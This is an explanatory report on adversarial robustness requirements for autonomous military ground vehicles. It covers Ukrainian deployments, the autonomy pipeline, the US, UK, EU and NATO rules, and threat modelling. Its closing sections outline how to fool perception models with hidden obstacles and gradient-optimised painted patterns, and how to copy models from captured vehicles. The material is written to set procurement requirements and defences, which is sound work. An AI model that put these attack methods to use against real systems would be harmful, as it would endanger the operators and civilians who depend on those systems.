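# Adversarial robustness requirements for autonomous ground vehicles in defence

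## The vehicle, its software, and what counts as hostile manipulation

An unmanned ground vehicle is a land vehicle with no crew on board. A remote operator, the vehicle's own software, or both together may drive it. Armed forces use such vehicles mostly to carry supplies over ground where a crewed truck would probably not survive, and they are beginning to hand the driving to software with machine-learned parts. Besides shooting at the vehicle, an enemy can attack its software, for example by hiding an obstacle from the sensors or feeding the satellite receiver a false position. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a system keeps performing acceptably when an opponent tries to make it fail. An adversarial robustness requirement is a clause in a specification or contract that specifies how robust the system must be, in terms that somebody can check before the vehicle enters service.

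### What armies use the vehicles for

Most of the current experience comes from Ukraine. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) gives the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's count of 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. Attack drones that a pilot steers by live video have made the strip near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, and the vast majority of the missions are supply runs. The rest include casualty evacuation, reconnaissance, laying and clearing mines, launching drones and direct strikes. Units earn points towards equipment by logging successful missions, so the count probably omits failed ones. There may be many failures. InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), which relays an interview with a battalion commander, reports that a vehicle on an active sector usually lasts three or four missions.

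Ukraine ordered over 22,000 ground robots between January and July 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*. The United States committed over $115 million to its own programmes that year and is pursuing more complex autonomous systems. Armed vehicles are a small part of ground robot use so far, but they no longer operate only alone or in pairs. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes a group attack in which Russian drones defeated all the robots.

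### Remote driving and autonomy

In the simplest arrangement, a person does all the driving, watching camera pictures and sending steering and speed commands over a radio or satellite link. The Humvees in *Ukraine's army is turning Humvees into remote-controlled vehicles connected by Starlink* (Amir, 2026) are an example. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of off-road remote driving, stresses that the operator has to judge the terrain from incomplete and delayed feedback. At 15 km/h, a half-second delay puts the vehicle two metres ahead of where the screen shows it.

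Feng and colleagues describe four modes on the continuum between full remote driving and full autonomy. In direct teleoperation, the operator does everything. In safeguarded teleoperation, the software can override a dangerous command, and in shared control the person and the software both steer. Under supervised autonomy, the software drives while a person watches and steps in when needed. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from Dstl, the UK defence ministry's science laboratory, reserves the word "autonomy" for systems that use AI to determine their own course of action. It distinguishes autonomy from automation by the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed in advance. By this definition, a vehicle that replays a recorded track is automated, while one that finds its own way round a newly fallen tree is autonomous.

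A Ukrainian trial in October 2026 shows supervised autonomy in practice. *На Харківському напрямку НРК вперше виконав місію під управлінням ШІ* (2026), from the Kharkiv news outlet Обʼєктив, reports that the Lava regiment, a drone unit of the National Guard, sent a supply vehicle along a 20 km route in combat conditions. Another vehicle had already driven the route and scanned it with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to make a three-dimensional model of the terrain. The supply vehicle followed this model while its cameras detected the road, verges and obstacles. Software drove 93% of the distance, and the operator took over for the remaining 1.4 km.

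That percentage depends on the route as much as on the software. According to InternetUA, the battalion commander said in an interview that AI can so far drive only 20 to 30% of typical routes on average, because of difficult terrain and barriers, and that the operator had taken control in the trial just before dense vegetation. The regiment called its run the first of its kind. The manufacturer Tencore made the same claim about a 17-hour front-line route, which Katola (2026) covers in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, although three weeks earlier the company had described its own first combat mission as only "maybe" the world's first.

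### The example vehicle

A supply vehicle of the same general kind serves as the worked example. It is an invention, and all its figures are illustrative.

| Feature | Example vehicle (invented, figures illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Task | Carries supplies; unarmed |
| Route | 10 km, off road |
| Journey time | 40 minutes when undisturbed, an average of 15 km/h (about 4.2 m/s) |
| Sensors | Cameras, thermal imager, lidar, satellite navigation receiver |
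| Link | Radio, to a remote operator |
| Driving | Supervised autonomy: the software drives, the operator can take over |
| Armed variant | Adds a remotely operated gun with automatic target selection |

The thermal imager forms a picture from heat, so it works at night. The armed variant shares the chassis and driving software, but misinterpreting its sensor data can lead it to fire at the wrong target rather than drive into a ditch, and different legal rules apply.

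### From a laser pulse to the wheels

Autonomy software turns sensor data into driving decisions. Its four main parts are perception, localisation, planning and control. *Autoware in Construction* (2026), a study of fitting a widely used open-source driving package to a dump truck, also counts sensing, mapping and the vehicle interface as components. It finds that several assumptions the package's developers made for public roads do not hold in off-road work.

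*AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to follow a single reading from start to finish. The vehicle is a one-fifth-scale research truck that the University of Texas at Austin and the US Army Research Laboratory built to drive itself over rough ground at 6 to 10 m/s. Suppose a ditch crosses its path.

The lidar sends out laser pulses, times their echoes and produces a new set of points ten times a second. A pulse that would have hit level ground passes over the near edge of the ditch and reflects from lower down. The software cannot use the resulting point without the truck's position when the pulse left, which localisation provides. AlphaTruck estimates its position and orientation 200 times a second by comparing each lidar scan with the previous one and adding readings from a motion sensor, which arrive at that same rate. This estimate drifts, so the truck corrects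 it against an earlier map if one exists and by satellite navigation if not.

Perception then places the point in a grid of ground heights, where it shows up as a hole. Meanwhile, a perception model, the machine-learned component that interprets sensor data, labels the types of surface in the camera images 24 times a second, and the software merges these labels with depth measurements into a view from above. Together, the grid and this view give the planner a penalty for crossing each patch of ground, which is high for the hole.

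The planner generates 600 candidate sequences of steering and throttle commands, each covering the next two seconds in steps of a fiftieth of a second. For each candidate, it predicts the truck's path and calculates a penalty for the ground along it. It then combines the candidates into one command, giving the most weight to those with the lowest penalties. With a simple model of the truck's motion, it repeats this process 50 times a second. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s covers 20 m in two seconds. The example vehicle would cover a little over 8 m, so the ditch must appear in the map roughly that far ahead for a planner of this kind to steer round it.

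In the control stage, the computer carries out the result by limiting steering and throttle values to a safe range, attaching a checksum and sending them to the motor controller. The checksum is a number used to detect corruption in transit, so it cannot detect a well-formed command based on a wrong map.

That gap matters because, as Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, perception feeds planning and control directly, with little human oversight in between, so a disturbance to perception can change how the vehicle drives. They expect the risk to grow as developers move to end-to-end designs, in which one network turns camera images straight into driving commands. Such a design also removes the height map, which an engineer could have checked to find out which stage went wrong.

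### When the radio link fails

AlphaTruck's emergency stop runs on its own hardware, separate from the operator's computer, and cuts motor power as soon as the radio link drops. This is surely right for a research truck with students standing nearby, but doubtful for a supply vehicle five kilometres into contested ground. A lost link would leave that vehicle stationary where enemy drones can find it, and anyone with a jammer can break the link.

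Engineers have proposed several other behaviours. The patent *Method for automatic recovery of lost communications for unmanned ground robots* notes that an operator who has to move to regain the link may walk into danger, and that some robots instead retrace their route home. *When Good Comms Go Bad*, older US military research, also covers retracing, as well as moving to higher ground, nearby open space or the last known position of the nearest teammate. In a convoy, vehicles can drop out of formation one by one to act as radio relays. *Communication Network Construction Behaviors for Robotic Convoying* (Noren, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on hardware, together with a behaviour for restoring a broken link.

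A vehicle with enough autonomy can also carry on without the link. The Lava regiment says it uses AI partly to depend less on a constant link. Like retracing, carrying on works only while the vehicle still knows where it is, and an enemy who jams the radio may well interfere with satellite navigation at the same time. The buyer of the example vehicle has to choose among these behaviours and state the choice in the requirement. For the armed variant, the requirement has to cover driving and the gun separately.

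### Four properties and one camouflage net

The UK Ministry of Defence requires its AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development*, a training card made with Dstl to prompt discussion in project teams, defines reliability as consistent performance within defined limits. Robustness means coping with inputs outside the intended design, whether the cause is environmental or malicious. Security means protection against threats, again including adversarial attacks.

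For a training card the overlap is harmless. In a contract it could leave a hole. A supplier might demonstrate robustness with mud and dust, demonstrate security by hiring people to break into the network, and never once try to deceive the cameras. It is safer to keep four properties apart:

- *Reliability*: the vehicle completes its route time after time under the conditions its designers planned for.
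- *Robustness to natural variation*: it copes when mud, dust, darkness or weather changes what the sensors pick up.
- *Cyber security*: outsiders cannot read, alter or take over its data, software and links.
- *Adversarial robustness*: it keeps performing acceptably while an opponent works to make it fail.

AlphaTruck's field record includes examples of natural variation. Direct sunlight in the lens saturated the camera image. Hot weather slowed the graphics processor enough to cause navigation failures, and in one deployment it shut down the onboard network router, which cut the communication link. To an operator, losing the link this way could look much like jamming.

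If the wind spreads a camouflage net left behind by friendly troops over a ditch on the example vehicle's route, most of the laser pulses reflect off the net at about the height of the surrounding ground. The height map shows no hole, the planner rates the patch as easy to cross, and the vehicle drives in. This is a failure of robustness to natural variation. If an enemy soldier stretches the same net over the same ditch to trap the vehicle, it is an evasion attack, meaning a change to what a trained model senses so that it gives a wrong output. (Strictly, the term applies only to the extent that the net misleads a learned component, though a plain height map fails in the same way.) Neither case is a cyber security failure, because nobody has tampered with the vehicle's passwords or code.

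The sensor data and the damage are identical in the two cases. The distinction may not matter to the engineer who has to improve the perception software, but it matters to whoever has to state how often the vehicle will fail. Write $f(x)$ for the chance that the vehicle fails in situation $x$, and $p(x)$ for how often that situation arises naturally. The natural failure rate is an average, $\sum_x p(x)\,f(x)$. Against a capable enemy, the relevant figure is closer to $\max_{x \in A} f(x)$, the worst result among the situations $A$ that the enemy can bring about. Suppose, for illustration, that a stray net covers a ditch on one run in 1,000 and that the vehicle drives into half of such ditches. Stray nets then cause a failure on one run in 2,000. An enemy who has a net and knows the route can raise that rate to one in two without any change to the vehicle. Ordinary test driving estimates the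 average, and even a large amount of it can miss the maximum.

If $A$ includes a pit five metres deep across the only track, taking the maximum makes the requirement worthless, because every vehicle fails. The requirement therefore needs a threat model, which states what the enemy wants, knows, can reach and can spend. The threat model also helps with the intermediate case, in which the enemy hangs the net to hide a trench from drones and has never heard of the supply vehicle. This is not an attack on the vehicle under the definition, because nobody was trying to make it fail. It is still an enemy action that the vehicle will meet, so it belongs in the operating domain, the description of the terrain, weather, missions and enemy actions under which the vehicle must work.

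### Who does what

The developer builds the vehicle and its software and knows best where the perception model is weak. The buyer's programme manager writes the requirement, controls the budget and is responsible for the schedule. An independent tester, who reports to neither of them, tests the vehicle against the requirement and in realistic use. The acceptance authority is the person or body entitled to accept the remaining risk and let the vehicle enter service.

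Dstl defines a test as a check of one function against a pass or fail criterion, and an evaluation as an overall judgement that combines many tests with experimental use. Verification means checking whether the builders met the specification, and validation means checking whether the result meets the user's need. The developer can test whether the height map marks a net-covered ditch at 8 m. Finding out whether a supply platoon still gets its loads through once the enemy has learned to hang nets requires an evaluation with real users.

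The acceptance authority needs all this evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. Dstl wants the case to include evidence against the system too, and warns that people who find none have probably not looked hard enough. Developers who are paid on delivery and programme managers who are running late have little incentive to look hard, which is why programmes use an independent tester and a red team, a group that plays the enemy and attacks the system to find its weaknesses. In the Lava trial, according to Обʼєктив, the regiment helped to set the technical requirements, took part in the field tests and then announced the result. That may be the quickest way to get a useful vehicle in wartime, but an acceptance authority would still want to hear from somebody whose job had been to make it fail.

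## Finding the rules that apply to a given vehicle

Before anyone tests whether an enemy can make the vehicle fail, somebody has to find out which rules require it to resist. The answer depends on who buys the vehicle, whether it carries a weapon, who chooses the targets and what kind of machine learning it contains. A buyer can work it out in six steps:

1. Identify the armed force that will buy and use the vehicle. Each follows its own ministry's rules, so a vehicle for two countries may have to meet two sets.
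2. List every configuration, including those that units may improvise, and mark the ones that carry a weapon.
3. For each armed configuration, write down who selects the targets: a person, the software, or the software while a person can stop it.
4. Check whether that configuration needs approval from senior officials, and whether an exemption applies.
5. List the machine-learned components and how the developer trained each one, because some test rules cover only certain kinds of learning.
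6. For each rule that remains, record its date, whom it binds and whether it gives a figure for robustness.

In the United States, the example supply vehicle and its armed variant separate at step 2.

### The American weapons directive

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes unarmed platforms, "whether autonomous or semi-autonomous", and anything else that is not a weapon system. The directive therefore does not cover the supply vehicle.

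The directive does not define "unarmed". Carrying crates of ammunition as cargo presumably does not arm a vehicle, but packing it with explosives and driving it at a bunker makes it a weapon. Ukrainian units already use ground robots for direct strikes. A buyer who expects a vehicle to be used this way should put that configuration on the list at the start.

For weapon systems, the directive has three clauses that bear on adversarial robustness:

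- Under paragraph 1.2.a, testing has to give sufficient confidence that the system functions as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary changes methods after watching the vehicle at work, so a test against a fixed set of decoys that the developer has already seen would hardly be enough.
- The same paragraph requires systems to be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.
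- Under paragraph 2.9.b, the military departments have to design systems with AI to be resilient in real-world settings and "against adversarial attacks and spoofing".

The glossary broadens the second clause, the duty to minimise failures, by counting losses of function due to jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber attacks and infiltration of the supply chain as failures. A supplier therefore cannot argue that the vehicle worked properly and the enemy merely tricked it. But the glossary also narrows the clause by defining "minimising" as reducing unintended engagements, the use of force against people or objects that nobody meant to target, to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. The clause does not clearly cover the armed variant driving into a ditch hidden under a camouflage net, because the vehicle has failed without using force against an unintended target. The other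 two clauses probably cover this case.

None of the three contains a number. The confidence must be "sufficient" and the level of unintended engagements "acceptable". Section 3 of the directive comes closest to setting a pass mark. It requires tests to verify that the AI is "robust according to design requirements", so the standard depends on what those requirements say. If the buyer's requirements don't mention nets over ditches, a vehicle that is fooled by every such net can still pass. The directive sets no minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons, but it makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing their establishment.

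### Who selects the target

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive's categories depend on the operator's role in choosing targets, not on how advanced the software is. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention. If an operator can step in and stop it, the directive calls it operator-supervised but still counts it as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which to engage.

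The description of the armed variant as having a "remotely operated gun with automatic target selection" does not settle which category it belongs to. The software could mark a truck on the screen and wait for the operator, or it could mark the truck and fire without waiting. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) warns that contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, so the buyer has to ask what the gun does in each mode.

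| What the armed variant does (illustrative) | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Software marks possible targets; the operator decides on each one | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The operator selects one particular column of trucks; software chooses the order and timing of shots | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Software selects and fires at any enemy truck; the operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
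| Software selects and fires at drones attacking the vehicle; the operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous, defensive | No, by exemption |
| Software selects and fires at soldiers approaching the vehicle; the operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |

The second and third rows differ in what counts as a specific target group. The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example, and rules out a general class or model of tank. Just Security argues that the limits are still unclear. In its example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one.

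The armed variant would face the same difficulty because it takes 20 minutes to cover 5 km. A column that the operator selected at the start of the drive may have mixed with other traffic by the end. Scattering is also an obvious countermeasure for an enemy who knows how the gun works. The buyer could require each selection to lapse after a set time, so that the operator has to select again.

Operating modes also complicate classification. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no mode in which they are "intended to function" as autonomous ones, so classification depends on intention as well as capability. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, however, an operator makes the final decision to engage. If the armed variant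 has a dormant autonomous mode that only a software setting keeps off, an attacker might change that setting. The buyer should therefore protect the setting, whichever category the lawyers choose.

### The senior review and its exemptions

Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

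Before development, the reviewers verify that there are plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". Before fielding, they verify that testers have assessed its performance under such conditions and shown that the programme can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. They also verify that somebody is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data and use that could cause failures. The testing must be proportionate to the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could do. A machine gun that can fire on people therefore needs stronger evidence than one that can fire only at drones, but the directive does not specify how much stronger.

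Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, by engaging equipment (not people) in attacks that are too fast or too numerous for manual defence;
- operator-supervised weapons that engage equipment to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles in operational use;
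- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

The Congressional Research Service says the review also applies to semi-autonomous systems, but the directive exempts them, and a buyer should follow the directive.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles matters most for the armed variant, because drones are a main threat to ground robots near the front. The exemption applies to operator-supervised weapons, which the Department of Defense defines as giving operators the ability to intervene and end an engagement. If the enemy jams the radio and then sends drones, operators can't intervene, and the exemption arguably no longer covers the gun. The buyer could have the gun stop firing when the link drops, but this would leave the vehicle defenceless during the attack. The alternative is to submit the unsupervised mode for senior review.

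The directive also has a general rule that a weapon must end an engagement or get further input from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement in line with its commander's and operator's intentions. If jamming cuts the link, the operator cannot give that input, so the weapon has to end the engagement. The driving software can carry on towards the destination without the link, but a semi-autonomous gun still needs the operator to select any new target.

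The robustness clauses still apply to weapons that are exempt from the review, and they cover semi-autonomous weapons as well. Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary acquisition process, and the directive calls for the programme to document, before development and again before fielding, why it is exempt. A programme that is unsure can ask the department's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group whether it needs the review. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review requirement. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver.

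Few public precedents exist. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. A spokesperson later told DefenseScoop (2023), a defence technology news site, that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. People outside the department cannot tell whether reviewers have ever rejected a system for being too easy to deceive.

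### The update ordered in June 2026

These rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders the Secretary of War (a newer title for the Secretary of Defense) to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year.

The deadline for the update was 3 September. As of early December, there is no sign of a published update or of a news report that the department has issued one, though it may have approved a text without releasing it. Until a new text appears, buyers can work only from the January 2023 version, and nobody can reliably describe what the update changes. A programme office inside the department can ask about the update. Congress could also learn of it before the public, because the Secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days.

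Opinions differ on how much the update should change. Jack Shanahan, a former Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the deadline was tight but achievable if the changes were modest. Just Security calls for tighter definitions but no overhaul. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes treating the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If the department adopted this, the directive might partly cover even the supply vehicle, because its cameras could feed a targeting network while it delivers water. Someone would have to decide whether the cameras had become part of a weapon.

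DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes Senator Ruben Gallego's warning to the Secretary that a rushed revision could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. He argued that such an incident could cost the United States access to bases or airspace, which gives foreign adversaries a reason to trigger one by manipulating hastily fielded systems. His argument about motive is sound. An enemy may gain more by tricking the armed variant into firing on a village than by destroying it, so a threat model that assumes the enemy only wants to stop the vehicle would miss this attack. It is not known whether the revision will weaken the safeguards.

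Congress may add rules of its own. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, reports that drafts of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 include provisions on autonomous weapons policy. If a contract cites only "Directive 3000.09", new legislation or a yearly review could change its requirements before the vehicle is finished. It is better to cite the directive by date and agree in advance who pays for changes if a new version arrives.

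### What still binds the unarmed vehicle

The weapons directive does not cover the supply vehicle, but NSPM-11 does. Section 2 applies to all AI that the national security agencies adopt, armed or not. It requires the AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing.

The White House memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not designed for. This definition doesn't mention an opponent, so a vehicle could meet it by coping with mud and dust alone. Another passage requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. No ground vehicle could meet this requirement if it were taken literally, because anyone can degrade a camera with paint. To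 use it, the buyer has to turn it into a list of specific attacks and a level of performance to maintain under each.

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.101, sets more practical duties. Operational testing assesses whether typical users can do the mission with the system under realistic conditions. Live fire testing assesses how well a system survives attack and, for weapons, how effectively it harms its targets. The manual applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems on any acquisition route and does not exclude unarmed ones. It requires survivability testing to include evasion attacks and data poisoning (tampering with a model's training, validation or test data).

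The manual requires testers to find out how the supply vehicle performs under attack, but no American rule specific to AI states how well it has to perform. If testers reported that nets defeat the perception software half the time, the programme manager could correctly reply that this violates no rule. The manual also applies to the armed variant, but there testers can at least cite the directive's clauses on adaptive adversaries and adversarial attacks.

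The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled with the correct answers, such as pictures with every ditch outlined by hand. It does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI", a gap that grows as the technology develops. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error from rewards, often in simulation. Generative AI includes the large models that produce text and images. The department promised to update the manual when test procedures for these types of AI had matured. A buyer should check the department's Directives Division website for a later version before citing the December 2024 text.

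Suppose the example vehicle's perception model was trained on labelled images and its planner is ordinary code that compares candidate paths. The manual then covers the perception model. If the supplier later replaces the planner with one that learned to drive by reinforcement learning, or adds a generative model that reads the operator's written orders, the manual does not cover the new component. The text is less clear about the rest of the vehicle. The more reasonable reading is that the vehicle remains covered and only the procedures for the new component are missing, since excluding the whole system would let a supplier escape the manual by adding a single small component. The manual's procedures also provide for systems with several models, and have testers consider each model and their combined effect. Excluding the new component does not make it harder to attack, so the buyer has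 to write the missing tests into the contract.

Oversight also varies with a programme's importance. The department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves exceptions to the manual for systems on an official oversight list. A small purchase of supply vehicles may well not be on that list, in which case the Director may not notice if someone drops the tests of how the vehicles perform under attack.

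Ordinary cyber security rules apply to the supply vehicle as well, but they will not find the camouflage net.

### The British rules

The British rules cover both example vehicles because they apply to AI throughout defence, not only in weapons. The Ministry of Defence published them in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The document is Part 1, which in joint service publications contains directions that staff must follow, while Part 2 is for guidance.

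JSP 936 puts into practice the ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, one of which requires systems to be reliable, robust and secure. A system has to perform within acceptable limits, and the ministry has to keep reviewing and testing those limits, particularly when the system learns or moves to a new setting. Because the principle also covers security, a project team cannot leave security entirely to the people who run the network. Neither the principle nor the American directive gives a figure for "acceptable", so the project has to choose one and defend it.

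In Britain, the project team assesses the ethical risk of its planned use of AI. Decisions on riskier uses go to more senior people, and the most serious go to ministers. A Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major defence organisation oversees how the organisation applies the rules. An armed vehicle whose operator selects each target avoids the senior review in the United States but still needs a risk assessment in Britain, as does an unarmed version.

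The two example vehicles would probably need separate assessments even though they share driving software, because only the armed one can shoot someone by mistake. Failure rates from ordinary test driving don't account for enemy attacks, so the team should assess each vehicle under attack before setting the risk level, which determines who decides.

### The European Union and NATO

The European Union AI Act's detailed provisions on attacks against AI do not apply to either example vehicle. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private manufacturers as well as armies.

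The word "exclusively" matters to a manufacturer because if it also sells the supply vehicle to fire brigades, the civilian version comes within the Act. The recitals, the explanatory text at the front of the Act, extend this to temporary changes of use, so an army that lends its vehicles for flood relief could bring them within the Act while the relief work lasts. The Act's requirements then depend on whether the system counts as high-risk. For high-risk systems, Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model err. A defence buyer can use this list in a contract, but the article does not specify how many attacks a system must withstand.

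*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, a 2025 white paper from the European Defence Agency, makes recommendations for governments and industry. The agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on military equipment, cannot impose them. They are binding for a vehicle only if a national ministry adopts them or a buyer writes them into a contract. An EU member's own defence ministry is therefore the place to look for binding rules.

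NATO's principles of responsible use for AI, which the allies adopted in 2021, call for testing the safety, security and robustness of AI applications throughout their lives. They are political commitments and set no technical limits. NATO also issues technical standards through standardisation agreements, which take effect in a member country once it ratifies and implements them. Some of these may apply to the vehicle's radio, its control interface or its resistance to heat and vibration. No public NATO standard seems to set a level of adversarial robustness for ground vehicles, but some standards are not public, so the buyer should ask the national standardisation office.

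### Whom the rules bind

Even a binding rule may not bind the company that builds the vehicle. Directive 3000.09, Manual 5000.101 and JSP 936 are instructions from a ministry to its own staff. If the staff ignore them, the ministry can discipline somebody or withhold approval, but it cannot make the supplier repair the vehicle for free unless the contract contains the requirement. The buyer therefore has to turn each applicable clause into a contract term.

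| Document | Force | Supply vehicle | Armed variant | What the buyer has to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | Binds the US department | Excluded | Applies; senior review depends on the mode | What counts as "sufficiently robust", and against which countermeasures |
| White House memorandum NSPM-11 | Binds US agencies | Applies | Applies | An enemy, and the level of performance to maintain |
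| Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 | Binds the US department | Applies, except to some kinds of AI | Applies, with the same exception | Pass marks, and tests for the excluded kinds of AI |
| JSP 936 | Binds the UK ministry | Applies | Applies, probably at a higher risk level | The limits of acceptable performance |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Excluded while use is exclusively military | Excluded while use is exclusively military | Any of its provisions that the buyer wants to borrow |
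| European Defence Agency white paper | Guidance | Optional | Optional | A contract clause to make it binding |
| NATO principles of 2021 | Political commitment | Applies in general terms | Applies in general terms | All technical detail |

The directive's clauses on adaptive adversaries, adversarial attacks and spoofing do not apply to the supply vehicle, so an American buyer has to write more of the requirements for it than for the armed variant, even though it is less dangerous. The buyer can copy those clauses into the contract and add figures, but the supplier will charge for meeting them, and a programme manager who is short of money may ask why an unarmed truck needs a requirement that no rule imposes. The buyer has to justify the requirement by the threats that the vehicle will meet on its route.

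## Listing and ranking the threats

The threat model has to describe the attacker in enough detail for an engineer to work out what they could do to the vehicle. It should state the attacker's aim, knowledge, access, budget and available time.

### Building the threat model

The buyer should settle the aim first, because it determines which attacks are worth the enemy's trouble:

- *Stop* the vehicle, for example by hiding a ditch under a net.
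- *Delay* it. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list an attack in which a harmless object makes the planner so cautious that it halts or takes a detour.
- *Divert* it, for example with a false satellite position.
- *Capture* it, for the cargo or for the software.
- *Cause a wrongful engagement*, which is possible only with the armed variant.

Access means whatever the enemy can reach, including the ground beside the track, the radio spectrum, the data ports of a captured vehicle and the supplier's training data. Time means how long the enemy can prepare and how long the effect has to last. The example vehicle has to notice a ditch from about 8 m away, so a disguise only has to work until the vehicle is that close.

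Two invented attackers show how far apart the answers can be.

| | Infantry platoon (illustrative) | Electronic warfare and intelligence units (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop or delay | Divert, capture, cause a wrongful engagement |
| Knowledge | Has watched the route for weeks | Has also run the software of a captured vehicle |
| Access | The ground beside the track | Radio spectrum, captured computers, perhaps a supplier |
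| Budget | Nets, paint, scrap metal | Transmitters, lasers, engineers |
| Time | One night | Several months |

A requirement that covers only the platoon costs much less to meet. Both attackers know the route, which is realistic. An interviewee in Euromaidan Press's *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* had seen operators send supply vehicles down the same route for half a year.

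### What the attacker knows about the model

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers on machine learning by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and structure. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to feed the model inputs and read its answers. A grey-box attacker falls in between and may know, for example, the model's structure but not its learned values.

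With the internals in hand, the attacker can calculate an attack. Let $x$ be a camera image of an obstacle, $g$ the perception model and $t$ the wrong answer that the enemy wants, such as "clear track". The attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces it:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x+\delta)=t$$

Software can compute how a slight change to each pixel would change the model's output, adjust all the pixels to push the output towards what the attacker wants, and repeat. A painted pattern also has to work from many distances and angles and in different light. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe Expectation over Transformation, a method that optimises the pattern's average effect over a chosen range of viewing conditions. The enemy can do all of this indoors and visit the route only once, to place the pattern.

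An enemy who can only watch the vehicle has a much harder job. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind because they use interfaces that are open to ordinary users, but a vehicle crossing a field has no such interface. The enemy can't submit 10,000 images and read the labels, and sees only whether the vehicle slowed, swerved or drove on, perhaps a few times a day. Those observations are enough to discover that nets work but hardly enough to design a subtle pattern.

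The watcher can get round this by designing the pattern on a different model and hoping that it also fools the vehicle's model. NIST calls this carry-over between models transferability. It is more likely if the supplier started from a perception model that anyone can download, so the buyer should ask which model the supplier started from.

An enemy that has only watched the vehicles can get close to white-box knowledge by capturing one. On a workbench, it can show the cameras as many pictures as it likes, and if the supplier left the model unencrypted, it can copy the model. Suppose, for illustration, that the enemy recovers a working computer from one run in 100. Over 200 runs, the chance that it recovers at least one is $1-0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. A unit with 20 vehicles that each make one run a day completes 200 runs in ten days. The threat model should therefore assume capture, and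 the buyer should concentrate on limiting what the enemy learns from it.

The captured machine could be a drone instead of a ground vehicle. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian companies developing standalone modules, which are compact chips with navigation and target recognition software, for systems ranging from small attack drones to turrets on ground vehicles. If the example vehicle used such a module, the enemy could prepare an attack on it by studying one recovered from a crashed drone.

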